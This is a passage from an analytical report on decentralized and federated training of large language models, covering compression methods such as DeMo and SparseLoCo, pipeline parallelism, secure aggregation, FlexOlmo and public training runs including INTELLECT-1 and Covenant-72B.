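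The largest comparison in the DeMo paper used models with 1.18 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. With k = 16, each GPU sent 55 megabytes per step instead of 2,417, a 44-fold reduction. The DeMo model scored slightly higher than the AdamW model on three standard tests, but the AdamW runs used recommended settings. When Peng and colleagues tuned AdamW thoroughly on a 300-million-parameter model, DeMo did worse for the same number of updates. This makes it doubtful that the lower loss in the DisTrO report came from a better optimizer.

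Peng and colleagues also concede that downloads grow with the number of workers, because each worker needs everyone else's patterns. With 45 workers sending 55 megabytes each, every worker would have to download as much as an uncompressed gradient, unless a server combined the patterns first. They intended DeMo mainly for a small number of data centers, whereas the 2024 announcement brought to mind a network of home computers.

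Sarfi and colleagues, who were developing a competing method, tested DeMo on a 512-million-parameter model with eight workers. DeMo's loss was 2.83, against 2.69 for AdamW and 2.76 for DiLoCo. Closing the 5% gap to AdamW would take about 2.8 times the compute, by the formula that Google researchers fitted to their DiLoCo experiments. Peng and colleagues found the opposite order, with DeMo ahead of DiLoCo at similar levels of compression. The ranking is uncertain because each team got better results with its own method, and neither tested models larger than about half a billion parameters. Both found that DeMo performs worse than well-tuned ordinary training. Nous has also trained a 15-billion-parameter model with DisTrO, but a single run of that size isn't enough to measure how much the compression reduced the model's quality.

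### SparseLoCo

SparseLoCo, which Sarfi and colleagues released in August 2025, combines compression with DiLoCo's rare exchanges. They first tried sending only the top-k entries of DiLoCo's pseudo-gradients, but the model got much worse, even with error feedback. They suspect that the outer momentum kept pushing the parameters that had received large updates, at the expense of the others.

They solved this by removing the outer momentum, which an error-feedback store can largely replace because it also accumulates past movement. Each replica takes H inner steps, scales its store by 0.95, adds its pseudo-gradient, sends the largest entries at 2 bits each and keeps the rest in the store. The replicas then average what they received and apply the average directly.

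The main comparison used 512 million parameters, 10 billion tokens and eight replicas. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo both synchronized every 15 steps. The last column multiplies the size of each update by the number of exchanges:

| Method | Entries sent | Loss | Size of one update | Total sent per replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, ordinary data parallelism | all | 2.69 | 1,020 MB | about 2,500 GB |
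| DiLoCo | all | 2.76 | 512 MB | 84 GB |
| DeMo | 0.8% | 2.83 | 10 MB | 24 GB |
| SparseLoCo | 3.1% | 2.70 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB |
| SparseLoCo | 0.8% | 2.79 | 5 MB | 0.9 GB |

SparseLoCo sent only the largest 3.1% of the entries in each update and nearly matched ordinary training, with about 900 times less data sent. It also beat DiLoCo, which sent 30 times as much data as SparseLoCo. Sarfi and colleagues suggest that sending only the largest entries reduces interference between replicas.

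These conditions are favorable, though, because 15 steps is a short interval for a run over the internet. The table below gives SparseLoCo's lowest loss across all levels of sparsification, with DiLoCo's loss in parentheses. The loss for ordinary training stays at 2.69.

| Steps between exchanges | 8 replicas | 16 replicas | 32 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.70 (2.76) | 2.74 (2.77) | 2.77 (2.82) |
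| 50 | 2.78 (2.81) | 2.80 (2.87) | 2.88 (2.93) |
| 100 | 2.82 (2.87) | 2.88 (2.94) | 3.02 (3.05) |

SparseLoCo performs best in every comparison, but with 32 replicas and 100 steps between synchronizations, its loss is 12% higher than ordinary training's. The savings from synchronizing less often and sending fewer entries also don't simply multiply. With eight replicas and 100 steps, the best result required sending 25% of the entries. Sending 3.1% gave a loss of 2.96, which was higher than DiLoCo's. This makes sense because 100 steps change more parameters substantially than 15 do.

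The largest controlled test used a two-billion-parameter model, 16 replicas and an interval of 50 steps. SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.36, about 0.9% higher than ordinary training's 2.34, while DiLoCo reached 2.37. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes SparseLoCo's largest use so far, training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Sarfi and colleagues considered a matched run in a data center too expensive. The nearest comparison they give is with K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in a data center on 40% more tokens. The internet-trained model scored 61.1% on MMLU, and K2 scored 63.9%. This shows that SparseLoCo can produce a respectable large model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of compression, because the two models also differ in data and design.

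### Splitting the model into stages

With all of these methods, each replica needs enough memory for a full model. Training with AdamW commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which hold the parameter, its gradient and the optimizer state. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 1,100 gigabytes, while a good consumer GPU has 24 or 32. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) concludes from this that a network of small operators has to split the model itself across machines.

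A language model is a stack of layers, and in pipeline parallelism each operator holds only a few consecutive layers, called a stage. The operator of stage 1 runs a batch through its layers and passes the results, called activations, to stage 2. The operator of the last stage calculates the loss and sends gradients back through the stages. When several operators hold the same stage, they average their updates for that stage only.

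Synchronizing less often doesn't reduce the traffic between stages. Stage 2 can't start on a batch until stage 1 has finished with it, so the stages must communicate constantly. Dividing individual layers among machines takes even more communication, and *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) finds that this limits the method's use across slow networks.

In *SWARM Parallelism* (2023), Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues noticed that pipelines become more practical as models get wider, which they call the square-cube law. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations, but the result has only n² entries to send. If n doubles, the work grows eightfold and the traffic fourfold, so the GPU does twice as much computation for each number it sends. They confirmed this over connections of 500 megabits per second. The GPUs were busy 18% of the time with a small language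 model and 82% of the time with a model whose layers were as wide as those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. A delay of 100 milliseconds, typical between continents, reduced the 82% to 60%.

The argument depends on the width of the layers, so a model that is deeper but no wider gains nothing unless each operator takes on more layers. It also assumes a fixed GPU speed, and a GPU ten times as fast needs ten times the bandwidth to stay equally busy.

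In an ordinary pipeline, one failed machine stops all the others. SWARM builds a temporary pipeline for each batch. Each machine can send its activations to any machine that serves the next stage, and faster machines get more work. If a machine disappears, the others send its work elsewhere. Every five minutes, a machine from the least busy stage can move to the busiest one, where it downloads that stage's current parameters. In a simulation based on real dropouts, these moves kept throughput at 96% of the optimum, compared with 83% without them.

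Ryabinin and colleagues ran SWARM for about four weeks on 400 cheap cloud GPUs. One team controlled all the machines, although the cloud provider could reclaim them at any time. The model had 1.01 billion parameters, but it reused each set of parameters in 16 layers, so it took as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model. Its learning curve was similar to that of ordinary data parallelism on 128 faster GPUs, which suggests that SWARM caused little or no loss of quality.

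### Compressing activations

SWARM sends activations at 8 bits per number, which still requires hundreds of megabits per second. Stronger compression is harder for activations than for gradients because an error in one layer's activations causes new errors in the layers after it. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, tried to compress activations 100-fold with top-k and another standard method, and training failed both times. Quantization also failed, and it can't compress 16-bit numbers more than 16-fold because each number needs at least one bit.

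A method first published as Protocol Models by the startup Pluralis Research changes the model so that its activations are easy to compress. Each layer adds its output to the activations it receives. Suppose the activations have three entries, and every layer may add only multiples of the pattern (1, 2, −1). If one layer adds 0.3 times the pattern and the next adds 0.2 times, the total is (0.5, 1.0, −0.5). The sender only has to transmit 0.5, and the receiver can reconstruct all three entries exactly. Each token also starts with its own values, which don't fit the pattern. Every operator keeps a fixed table of these values, so the sender can subtract them and the receiver can add them back.

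In the experiments, activations had 4,096 entries and layers could combine 40 patterns, which compressed the activations about 100 times. The system compresses the gradients sent back in the same way. Every 500 steps, it adjusts the patterns slightly to fit what the model is learning.

No information is lost in transit, but restricting the layers to 1% of the possible directions could still make the model worse. It didn't in the most complete test, where a model with 640 million parameters, trained on 12 billion tokens, reached a perplexity of 12.53, against 12.61 for an unrestricted model. A test with two billion parameters and simulated connections of 80 megabits per second also matched training in a data center, but it lasted only 12 hours. At the reported speed, the model would have processed about 26 million tokens in that time (or 200 million, if the speed is per GPU), while a model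 of that size would normally be trained on around 40 billion.

The largest test used an eight-billion-parameter model split into 32 stages, on cloud machines in four regions across North America, Europe and Asia. With connections as slow as 60 megabits per second, the model trained as fast as it did in a single region, with a similar learning curve. Without compression, it trained 13 times slower. The speed result is impressive, but these experiments don't show whether 40 patterns are enough for a large model trained on trillions of tokens.

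Researchers can combine compressed pipelines with the earlier methods. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) applies SparseLoCo to each pipeline stage separately, so operators who serve the same stage synchronize only occasionally.

### Operators without a usable model

Under DiLoCo or SparseLoCo, every operator ends each round with a full copy of the model and could run it, sell it or publish it. In the eight-billion-parameter pipeline, each stage held a single layer, about 3% of the model. An operator with only one layer can't ask the model a question or test it for dangerous capabilities. The operator may be able to estimate the model's size from the size and number of the stages, but can't estimate the total amount of training data unless someone discloses the schedule.

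This matters for attribution, because a legal duty to evaluate a model or secure its parameters only makes sense for someone who has the model. With pipelines, that could be a coordinator who collects all the stages, or nobody. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), by several of the same researchers, describes a design in which operators train and run the model together, but the full set of parameters is meant never to exist in one place.

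Splitting a model across machines doesn't by itself prevent operators from assembling a full copy. One operator from each stage would be enough if they cooperated. In a system like SWARM, a single patient operator might collect the parameters by moving from stage to stage, although the pieces would come from different moments in training.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a more radical design that removes the constant traffic between stages. Each block of layers has its own training objective, so a worker can train one block without waiting for the others. A coordinator then assembles the blocks. A small model that predicts text one byte at a time reached a perplexity of 3.89 with this method, compared with about 3.74 with ordinary training. The test is far too small to predict how a large model would do, and the numbers come from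 the company developing the method.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers often follow pre-training with reinforcement learning, especially to improve a model's reasoning. The model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, such as math exercises. A program scores the attempts, and an update makes the successful ones more likely.

Generating attempts is much easier to spread over the internet because it requires no gradients, so the machines doing it don't have to synchronize with each other. They download the model, send back text and occasionally fetch a newer version. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is around 40 kilobytes, which takes a few milliseconds to send at 100 megabits per second. These machines also need less memory. At 16 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes, compared with about 512 gigabytes for training it with AdamW.

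Distributing new versions of the model is the slow part. Downloading 64 gigabytes at 100 megabits per second takes 85 minutes, and if every machine waited for the latest version, most would be idle much of the time. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they keep generating attempts with the version they have while a smaller group of machines updates the model. The training program can partly correct for the difference between versions. If the old version gave a token a probability of 20% and the current one gives it 25%, the program can multiply that token's contribution to the update by 1.25. It usually caps this ratio, because an attempt from a very outdated version would otherwise distort the update.

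Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *INTELLECT-2* to train a model with 32 billion parameters, in what they describe as the first globally distributed run of its kind. Anyone could contribute machines to generate attempts, while dedicated training nodes calculated the updates and broadcast the new parameters. The resulting model improved on QwQ-32B, a leading reasoning model of the same size. This is good evidence that the approach works at this scale, but the comparison doesn't show how much the outdated attempts reduced the model's quality.

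This arrangement divides control differently than a pipeline does. Each contributor can hold a complete, usable model, but only the operators of the training nodes can change the version everyone else downloads.

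## Federated training and models merged from separate parts

In the methods described so far, a coordinator can send training text to anyone who has machines. But hospitals, banks and weapons laboratories hold data that privacy law, contracts or secrecy rules forbid them to share. Federated training lets them train a model together by sending only model updates to a server. Dong and colleagues write that federated training is mainly about privacy, while decentralized training is about finding enough computing power. A project can have both motives. Kryś and colleagues suggest that training without moving data could make private material such as car telemetry and camera recordings available for training, and could let countries train a model together while each keeps its data within its borders.

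### Phones and institutions

Early work on federated training was for phones. A typical task is to predict the next word someone will type, using messages that never leave the phone. There may be millions of phones, any of which can lose power or signal, so the server works with a different random group in each round. Researchers call this cross-device training. In cross-silo training, the participants are a few institutions with their own GPUs, and they usually know each other and have signed an agreement. Large language models need cross-silo training because training even a one-billion-parameter model with AdamW takes about 16 gigabytes of memory, more than most phones have.

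A round looks similar in both cases. *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (2024) describes a round in an early version of a system called Photon. The server checks which participants are available, selects some, and sends them the current model with training instructions. The rest of the round works much as in DiLoCo, with the server averaging the updates.

The server never receives the text, but it receives each update and can link it to its sender, which can expose private information. Someone who inspects a phone's latest update can sometimes work out individual words its owner typed, according to *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017).

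### How secure aggregation works

The server needs only the average of the updates. Bonawitz and colleagues, most of them at Google, designed a protocol that hides the individual updates from the server. Participants add random numbers, called masks, to their updates, and the masks cancel when the server adds everything up.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 5, 8 and 2 for a single parameter and want to combine them. They count in a circle from 0 to 99, so 106 becomes 6 and −9 becomes 91. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number: 37 for A and B, 64 for A and C, and 20 for B and C. In each pair, the hospital that comes first in the alphabet adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

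| Hospital | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 37 + 64 | 106 → 6 |
| B | 8 | − 37 + 20 | −9 → 91 |
| C | 2 | − 64 − 20 | −82 → 18 |
| Total | 15 | 0 | 115 → 15 |

The server receives 6, 91 and 18, gets a total of 15 and divides by three. It can't work out A's update from the 6, because any update could have produced a 6 with different masks. Real updates have millions or billions of entries and need as many masks, so each pair agrees only on a short random seed, from which both sides generate the same long list of masks.

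The scheme breaks if someone drops out. Suppose C agrees on its masks but then loses its connection. The server gets 6 + 91 = 97 instead of 13, the true sum of A and B's updates, because the 64 and the 20 no longer cancel. To prepare for this, every participant splits its secret key into shares at the start and gives one to each of the others. With a minimum number of C's shares, the server can rebuild C's key, reconstruct its masks, and subtract 84 from 97 to get 13.

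This repair creates a new risk, because C may only have been slow. If its 18 arrives after the server has reconstructed the masks, the server can add back the 84 to get 102, which wraps around to 2, C's actual update. To prevent this, each participant also adds a personal mask and splits that mask's seed into shares too. For each participant, the others will help the server remove either the pairwise masks or the personal mask, but never both.

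For 1,024 participants with about a million entries each, the protocol multiplies the data sent by 1.73. The number of pairs is a bigger obstacle, since a thousand participants form about half a million. A later version, SecAgg+, pairs each participant with only some of the others. *DisAgg* (2026) explains that this makes the server's workload grow roughly in proportion to the number of participants instead of its square.

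Small groups get less protection. If B and C share their numbers with the server, they can subtract 8 and 2 from the total and find A's 5. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), the original protocol is secure as long as N − D is greater than T, where N is the number of participants, D is the number who drop out and T is the number who collude. Three hospitals can therefore cope with one dropout and one colluder. Secure aggregation also can't prevent the finished model from revealing training data. Participants can reduce that risk by adding noise to their updates (differential privacy), but the noise makes the model worse.

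Secure aggregation makes attribution harder because the server can't tell what each participant contributed. It still knows who took part, since it has to know whose masks to remove. *SAFELearning* (2021) warns that an attacker can exploit this by submitting faulty parameters, which the server would have trouble detecting. A participant that skipped its training and sent back meaningless numbers would be similarly hard to identify. The coordinator can still calculate how much compute the run should have used, but it can't inspect individual updates to check that each participant did its share.

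### Federated language models

*Photon* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether federated training can produce a language model from scratch. Its models had up to 7 billion parameters. To train the largest, participants in Utah, Texas, Quebec and the Indian state of Maharashtra each used eight H100 GPUs. Every 500 steps, they sent their updates to a server in England, which averaged them. Plain averaging had worked poorly in the original DiLoCo experiments, but Sani and colleagues made it work with small batches and unusually high learning rates.

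The federated 7-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 13.8, against 16.6 for a centrally trained one. Sani and colleagues say the two runs had the same computational resources, but the result is less impressive given their timings, in which the federated run needed 95.5 hours of computing to reach the same perplexity as the central run did in 50.7. The batch sizes may explain the discrepancy. Each of the four participants used 1,024 sequences per step, as many as the entire central run, so after the same number of steps the federation would have processed four times as much text.

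Photon saved time only on communication:

| 7-billion-parameter model | Computing | Communication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central training method | 50.7 hours | 97.2 hours | 147.9 hours |
| Photon | 95.5 hours | 0.1 hours | 95.6 hours |

The formula for the communication times assumes a 10-gigabit-per-second connection for both methods. Central training would have finished first with the much faster links inside a data center.

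Photon's main runs didn't use private data either. Sani and colleagues split C4, a public collection of web text, at random, so every participant had similar material. In a separate test where participants had different kinds of text, training went about as well as with similar text when everyone took part in every round, but it was less steady when only some did. A 125-million-parameter model still trained successfully when four of eight participants dropped out in every round, but not when seven did. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 26.3% on MMLU, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

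More recent projects have federated larger models, but they started from existing ones. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that connects three US nuclear weapons laboratories: Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos. The laboratories tested it by continuing the pre-training of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on recent scientific papers split evenly among the sites. They then moved the system to classified machines, including the supercomputer El Capitan, and trained models on proprietary data held at all three laboratories. Federated training is meant for cases like this, and the project shows that institutions with very strict rules will use it. The paper's results cover processing speed, so they don't show how good the models are.

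A second project fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on chemistry tasks, using more than 1,700 GPUs at four US supercomputers. Each site had a different type of task. After eight rounds, the loss on test data had fallen from 1.39 to 0.37, lower than any site achieved alone. This gives a site good reason to join, but it doesn't show how much quality the group lost by not pooling its data. The sites had reserved their machines for the same period. In a smaller test without reservations, jobs went through each supercomputer's normal queue, and the wait could be longer than the training.

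*Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) compares federated training with training on pooled data, but only for fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter model. The researchers split medical records at random among simulated sites. With up to five sites, the federated model performed about as well as one trained on all the records together. With ten, it scored 3.9 percentage points lower at finding medical terms and 7.5 points lower at identifying how the terms were related.

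*Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) used a model with just 16 million parameters for its controlled comparison. The DiLoCo experiments are probably better evidence about large models, since the algorithm is nearly the same. They suggest a small loss of quality with a few participants, but they mostly used data that one company could distribute as it liked.

Kotevska and colleagues report that federations most often fail because people and institutions don't coordinate, and that legal approval and contracts can take as much planning as the technology. Computing may therefore not be what holds these projects back.

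### FlexOlmo

Participants in federated training have to keep exchanging updates while the model trains. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities, designed *FlexOlmo* to avoid this. Each data holder trains a separate part of the model on its own schedule, and the parts are merged afterward.

FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts. Every layer of an ordinary language model contains a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture of experts has several of these networks in each layer, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data. FlexOlmo's are trained separately:

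1. Ai2 trains a model with 7 billion parameters on one trillion tokens of public web text. Every data holder gets a copy.
2. Each data holder adds a second expert, which starts as a copy of the public one. It trains this new expert on 50 billion tokens of its own data, along with a list of numbers that helps the router recognize suitable text. The rest of the model stays frozen.
3. To merge the parts, someone puts all the experts into one model and combines their lists into a router. No further training is necessary.

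The experts stay compatible because each one is trained alongside the same frozen public model. In a smaller test, the merged model averaged 46.7 with this training and 38.8 without it, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. The router is a weaker point, because each expert has learned only when to take over from the public expert, not from the other new experts. Ai2 therefore gives every new expert a small penalty, so that the router picks it only when it is a clear match. Data holders can also select public documents that resemble their private data, which whoever merges the model can use to tune the router.

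Shi and colleagues tested FlexOlmo with three and then seven new experts. The table gives average scores on 24 and 31 tasks:

| Model | 3 new experts | 7 new experts |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 42.4 |
| Best model from a single data holder | 42.5 | 41.8 |
| Best earlier merging method | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo, router not tuned | 46.7 | 51.3 |
| FlexOlmo, router tuned | 47.8 | 52.4 |
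| Joint training on half the data, same compute | 46.3 | not tested |
| Joint training on all the data, twice the compute | 51.5 | not tested |

With seven new experts, FlexOlmo scored an average of 10 points higher than the public model, even though no data holder's own model beat the public model on average. The 10-point gain is a 24% improvement, lower than the paper's headline figure of 41%. A model trained jointly on all the data scored 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo in the smaller test, but training it took twice the compute.

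FlexOlmo needs more computation to run. The largest version has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token, compared with 7 billion for the public model. In another test, Ai2 added math and code experts to a stronger public model. The resulting FlexOlmo model scored 52.8, compared with 49.8 for an ordinary model trained with the same compute, but it needed 2.5 times as much computation to produce each answer.

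Ai2 itself assembled all seven data sets, which included news, code and Reddit posts, as stand-ins for data that companies might keep closed. The tests therefore show that the technique works, but they do not show whether independent companies would take part or produce experts of similar quality.

### Removing a part

If a data holder wants to leave, someone can delete its expert and router entry without retraining the model. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks. Data can't be removed this way from an ordinary model, because each document can affect every parameter. Deletion removes the data's influence most completely when nobody has tuned the router, since tuning adjusts all the entries together. It also affects only the copies that the person deleting the expert controls, so if a data holder has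 published its expert, others can keep using it.

An expert can also reveal some of its training data. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the math data and checked whether they could reproduce what followed. The math expert's own model did so for 1.6% of the documents, the merged model for 0.7%, and a public model not trained on them for 0.1%. For sensitive data, the researchers recommend training the expert with differential privacy.

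Contributions are much easier to trace in FlexOlmo than under secure aggregation, because each expert is a separate set of parameters from a known data holder. But there is no single training run, and no coordinator schedules all of the training. The person who merges the experts may not have trained anything. By the 6ND formula, the public model took about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP and each new expert at most a tenth of that, so most of the computation happened before any data holder got involved. These figures don't settle whether the law would count all of the computation as one total. A data holder can calculate its own share and look up the figure for the public model, but it may have no way of knowing which other experts someone will later add.

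## What the public runs achieved and how fast they are growing

Most of the experiments described so far ran on machines that a single organization owned or rented. Since late 2024, several startups have let outside operators join their training runs, and the largest of these runs produced a model with 72 billion parameters. Training it took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The startups use the word "decentralized" loosely, and their runs differ a lot in how many people took part and how much of the work the startup did itself.

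### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens between 10 October and 22 November 2024, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) credits 30 independent compute providers, including companies such as Hugging Face and people who gave only an online handle. They did not all take part at once. The run started with 4 nodes and peaked at 14, each a server with eight H100s, Nvidia's standard GPU for large training runs at the time. The servers were in up to eight data centers on three continents, so the run used small parts of several data centers rather than people's home computers.

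The nodes used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and sent their pseudo-gradients at 8 bits per number. They computed for about 38 minutes, then stopped to synchronize. The median exchange took 103 seconds when all the nodes were in the United States and 469 seconds, nearly 8 minutes, when they were on three continents. (Elsewhere the report gives rounder figures of 7 and 10 minutes.) Nodes spent 96% of their time computing in the first case and 83% in the second. Connections often slowed for no apparent reason, so a background program kept measuring the bandwidth between nodes and rearranged the ring in which they passed updates.

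Nodes joining and leaving caused more trouble than in the laboratory. Whenever a new node arrived, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the current model. Prime Intellect had tried letting the others continue, but this caused small spikes in the new nodes' loss, and the pauses were rare because new nodes came only every few days. When 4 of 12 nodes dropped out at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved checkpoint. In the DiLoCo paper's tests, each replica randomly lost half of its updates with little harm, so those tests may understate the danger of many nodes leaving suddenly.

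For quality, the closest central models in compute are two of Meta's LLaMA models from 2023, each trained on a trillion tokens:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag (commonsense) | ARC-Challenge (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 4.2 × 10^22 | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 7.8 × 10^22 | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 |

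INTELLECT-1 scores between the two models on MMLU and science questions and below both on HellaSwag. The comparison somewhat favors INTELLECT-1, because more than half of its training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a newer collection of web pages selected for educational value. On Epoch AI's overall capability score, INTELLECT-1 is about as good as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model that Alibaba released around the same time and trained with a similar amount of compute. That suggests training over the internet reduced quality only slightly, although a single overall score is an imprecise way to compare a general model with one made for programming.

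### INTELLECT-2 and the Nous Research runs

INTELLECT-2, from May 2025, applied reinforcement learning to QwQ-32B, a model Alibaba had already trained. Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes, and those generating attempts at problems used four times as much compute as those updating the model. In their acknowledgments, Jaghouar and colleagues thank only 18 compute contributors, 8 of whom had also supplied machines for INTELLECT-1. Many nodes can therefore belong to a fairly small group of people.

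Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, centrally, though lists of decentralized models sometimes include it because of its name. The project was similar to the previous one but larger, and used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI expects it to prepare the way for larger decentralized runs.

Nous Research began by testing its DisTrO optimizer on a 15-billion-parameter model in December 2024. It then built Psyche, a network whose nodes coordinate through the Solana blockchain, and used it to train a 40-billion-parameter model named Consilience. Only approved operators could take part, and they trained with DeMo. *Covenant-72B* reports that the version of Consilience it tests was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, which works out to about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly five times the compute used for INTELLECT-1.

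Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing, and 63.7% on HellaSwag. Under the same conditions, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and 70.3%. Meta's Llama 2 7B, trained centrally with less than a third of Consilience's compute, scored 41.7% and 76.2%, so FLOP can be a poor predictor of capability when a run goes wrong. These figures come from a competitor, which tested a checkpoint from Consilience's first run while the project was still going on. DeMo may partly explain the low scores, since it did worse than well-tuned ordinary training in small experiments, but the choice of data or settings could matter just as much.

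Nous has since used Psyche to refine a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* presents the result as its first production model post-trained entirely on the network, with nodes in several data centers. Nous claims that Hermes 4.3 nearly matches Nous's own earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

### Covenant-72B

The largest public run so far began on 12 September 2025. Covenant AI, a startup, ran it on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency, TAO. Bittensor is divided into subnets, each devoted to one kind of work, and one of Covenant AI's subnets paid operators for training. The finished model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

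In *Checkpoint-One*, an early progress report, Covenant AI invited anyone to join its run without approval. To be competitive, an operator needed at least eight B200s, an Nvidia GPU that is newer and faster than the H100. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the rental price of such a machine at about $50 an hour and concludes that the run was permissionless in its protocol but not in practice, since almost nobody could afford to join. Cruz runs a competing project, but the objection is fair, because a run that costs $1,200 a day to join attracts companies and serious investors but few hobbyists.

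At least 70 different participants contributed to the run. On average, 24.4 were active in each round, and the network used updates from 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20 per round. Validators, participants that score the others' updates, decided which ones to use. Turnout was lower than Covenant AI had planned for, so the team had to hold the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps and lengthen the schedule to reach the intended number of tokens.

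Operators used SparseLoCo with 30 inner steps. They computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for an average of 70 seconds, according to *Covenant-72B*, so they spent 94.5% of their time computing. That would be a big improvement on INTELLECT-1, with a model seven times as large. But the paper gives this figure for connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, and the numbers don't fit together:

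- Each update contained 1.6% of the entries at 14 bits each, or about 2 gigabytes. Uploading that at 110 megabits per second takes 143 seconds.
- Downloading the updates of 19 other participants at 500 megabits per second takes 10 minutes.

At those speeds, operators would have spent only about 62% of their time computing. The limits may have applied to each of an operator's eight GPUs separately, or the operators may have had much faster connections than the limits suggest. Either way, the 94.5% is not evidence of what an ordinary office connection could achieve.

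The quality of the model is the run's most impressive result. The last two columns are for versions fine-tuned for chat:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | Grade-school math | Competition math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 80.6 | 56.8 | 63.9 | 26.3 |
| K2 (65 billion parameters) | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 82.9 | 53.8 | 79.0 | 19.1 |
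| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 84.3 | 57.4 | 52.2 | 10.7 |

Covenant-72B is roughly level with Llama 2 and K2, two centrally trained models that took more compute. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and K2 from 2024, and developers have learned a lot about choosing data since then. The results suggest that an open network in 2025 could match what a data center achieved with similar compute a year or two earlier. Covenant-72B's MMLU score is also higher than the 61.1% in the earlier comparison by SparseLoCo's inventors, which may refer to a less finished version. In the last stage of pre-training, Covenant AI switched to a data mixture that included instructions, code and math, which improved the results on harder tasks. Covenant AI did the chat fine-tuning itself, outside the network.

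### The dispute over Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, about a month after the paper came out, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, called the promise that no single entity controls the network "a lie". According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, Dare accused Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's founders, of dominating the network's governing "triumvirate" and making changes on his own. He also alleged that Steeves had suspended payments of new TAO to Covenant AI's subnets, which were the team's income, and sold large amounts of TAO to put pressure on the team. The price of TAO fell by about 15%.

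Steeves responded the next day that he cannot suspend the payments and did not force the team out (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026).

These reports don't establish who is right. The dispute concerns a kind of control that has little to do with the training algorithm. Operators could join Covenant-72B without approval, and the model's parameters are public, but the run depended on paying operators. Anyone who could stop the payments could probably have stopped the training, since few operators would rent a $50-an-hour machine without being paid.

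Training on Bittensor continued without Covenant AI. TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* describes a run that began on 3 June 2026 on 128 machines, each belonging to a different person. The run is called consts-v0, after Steeves's online name, Const. Its model has 3 billion parameters, a twenty-fourth as many as Covenant-72B. The article, from a site for Bittensor enthusiasts, suggests that the same setup could train models with 100 billion parameters.

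### Pluralis and its volunteers

Pluralis Research, the startup that splits models into stages, trained its eight-billion-parameter model on cloud machines in 2025. That September, it opened a run called Node0 to volunteers. Pluralis reports that more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs helped train Node0's 7.5-billion-parameter model. This was by far the widest participation in any of these runs, but the run was short. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* puts the total at 36.6 billion tokens, or 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 3% of INTELLECT-1's compute.

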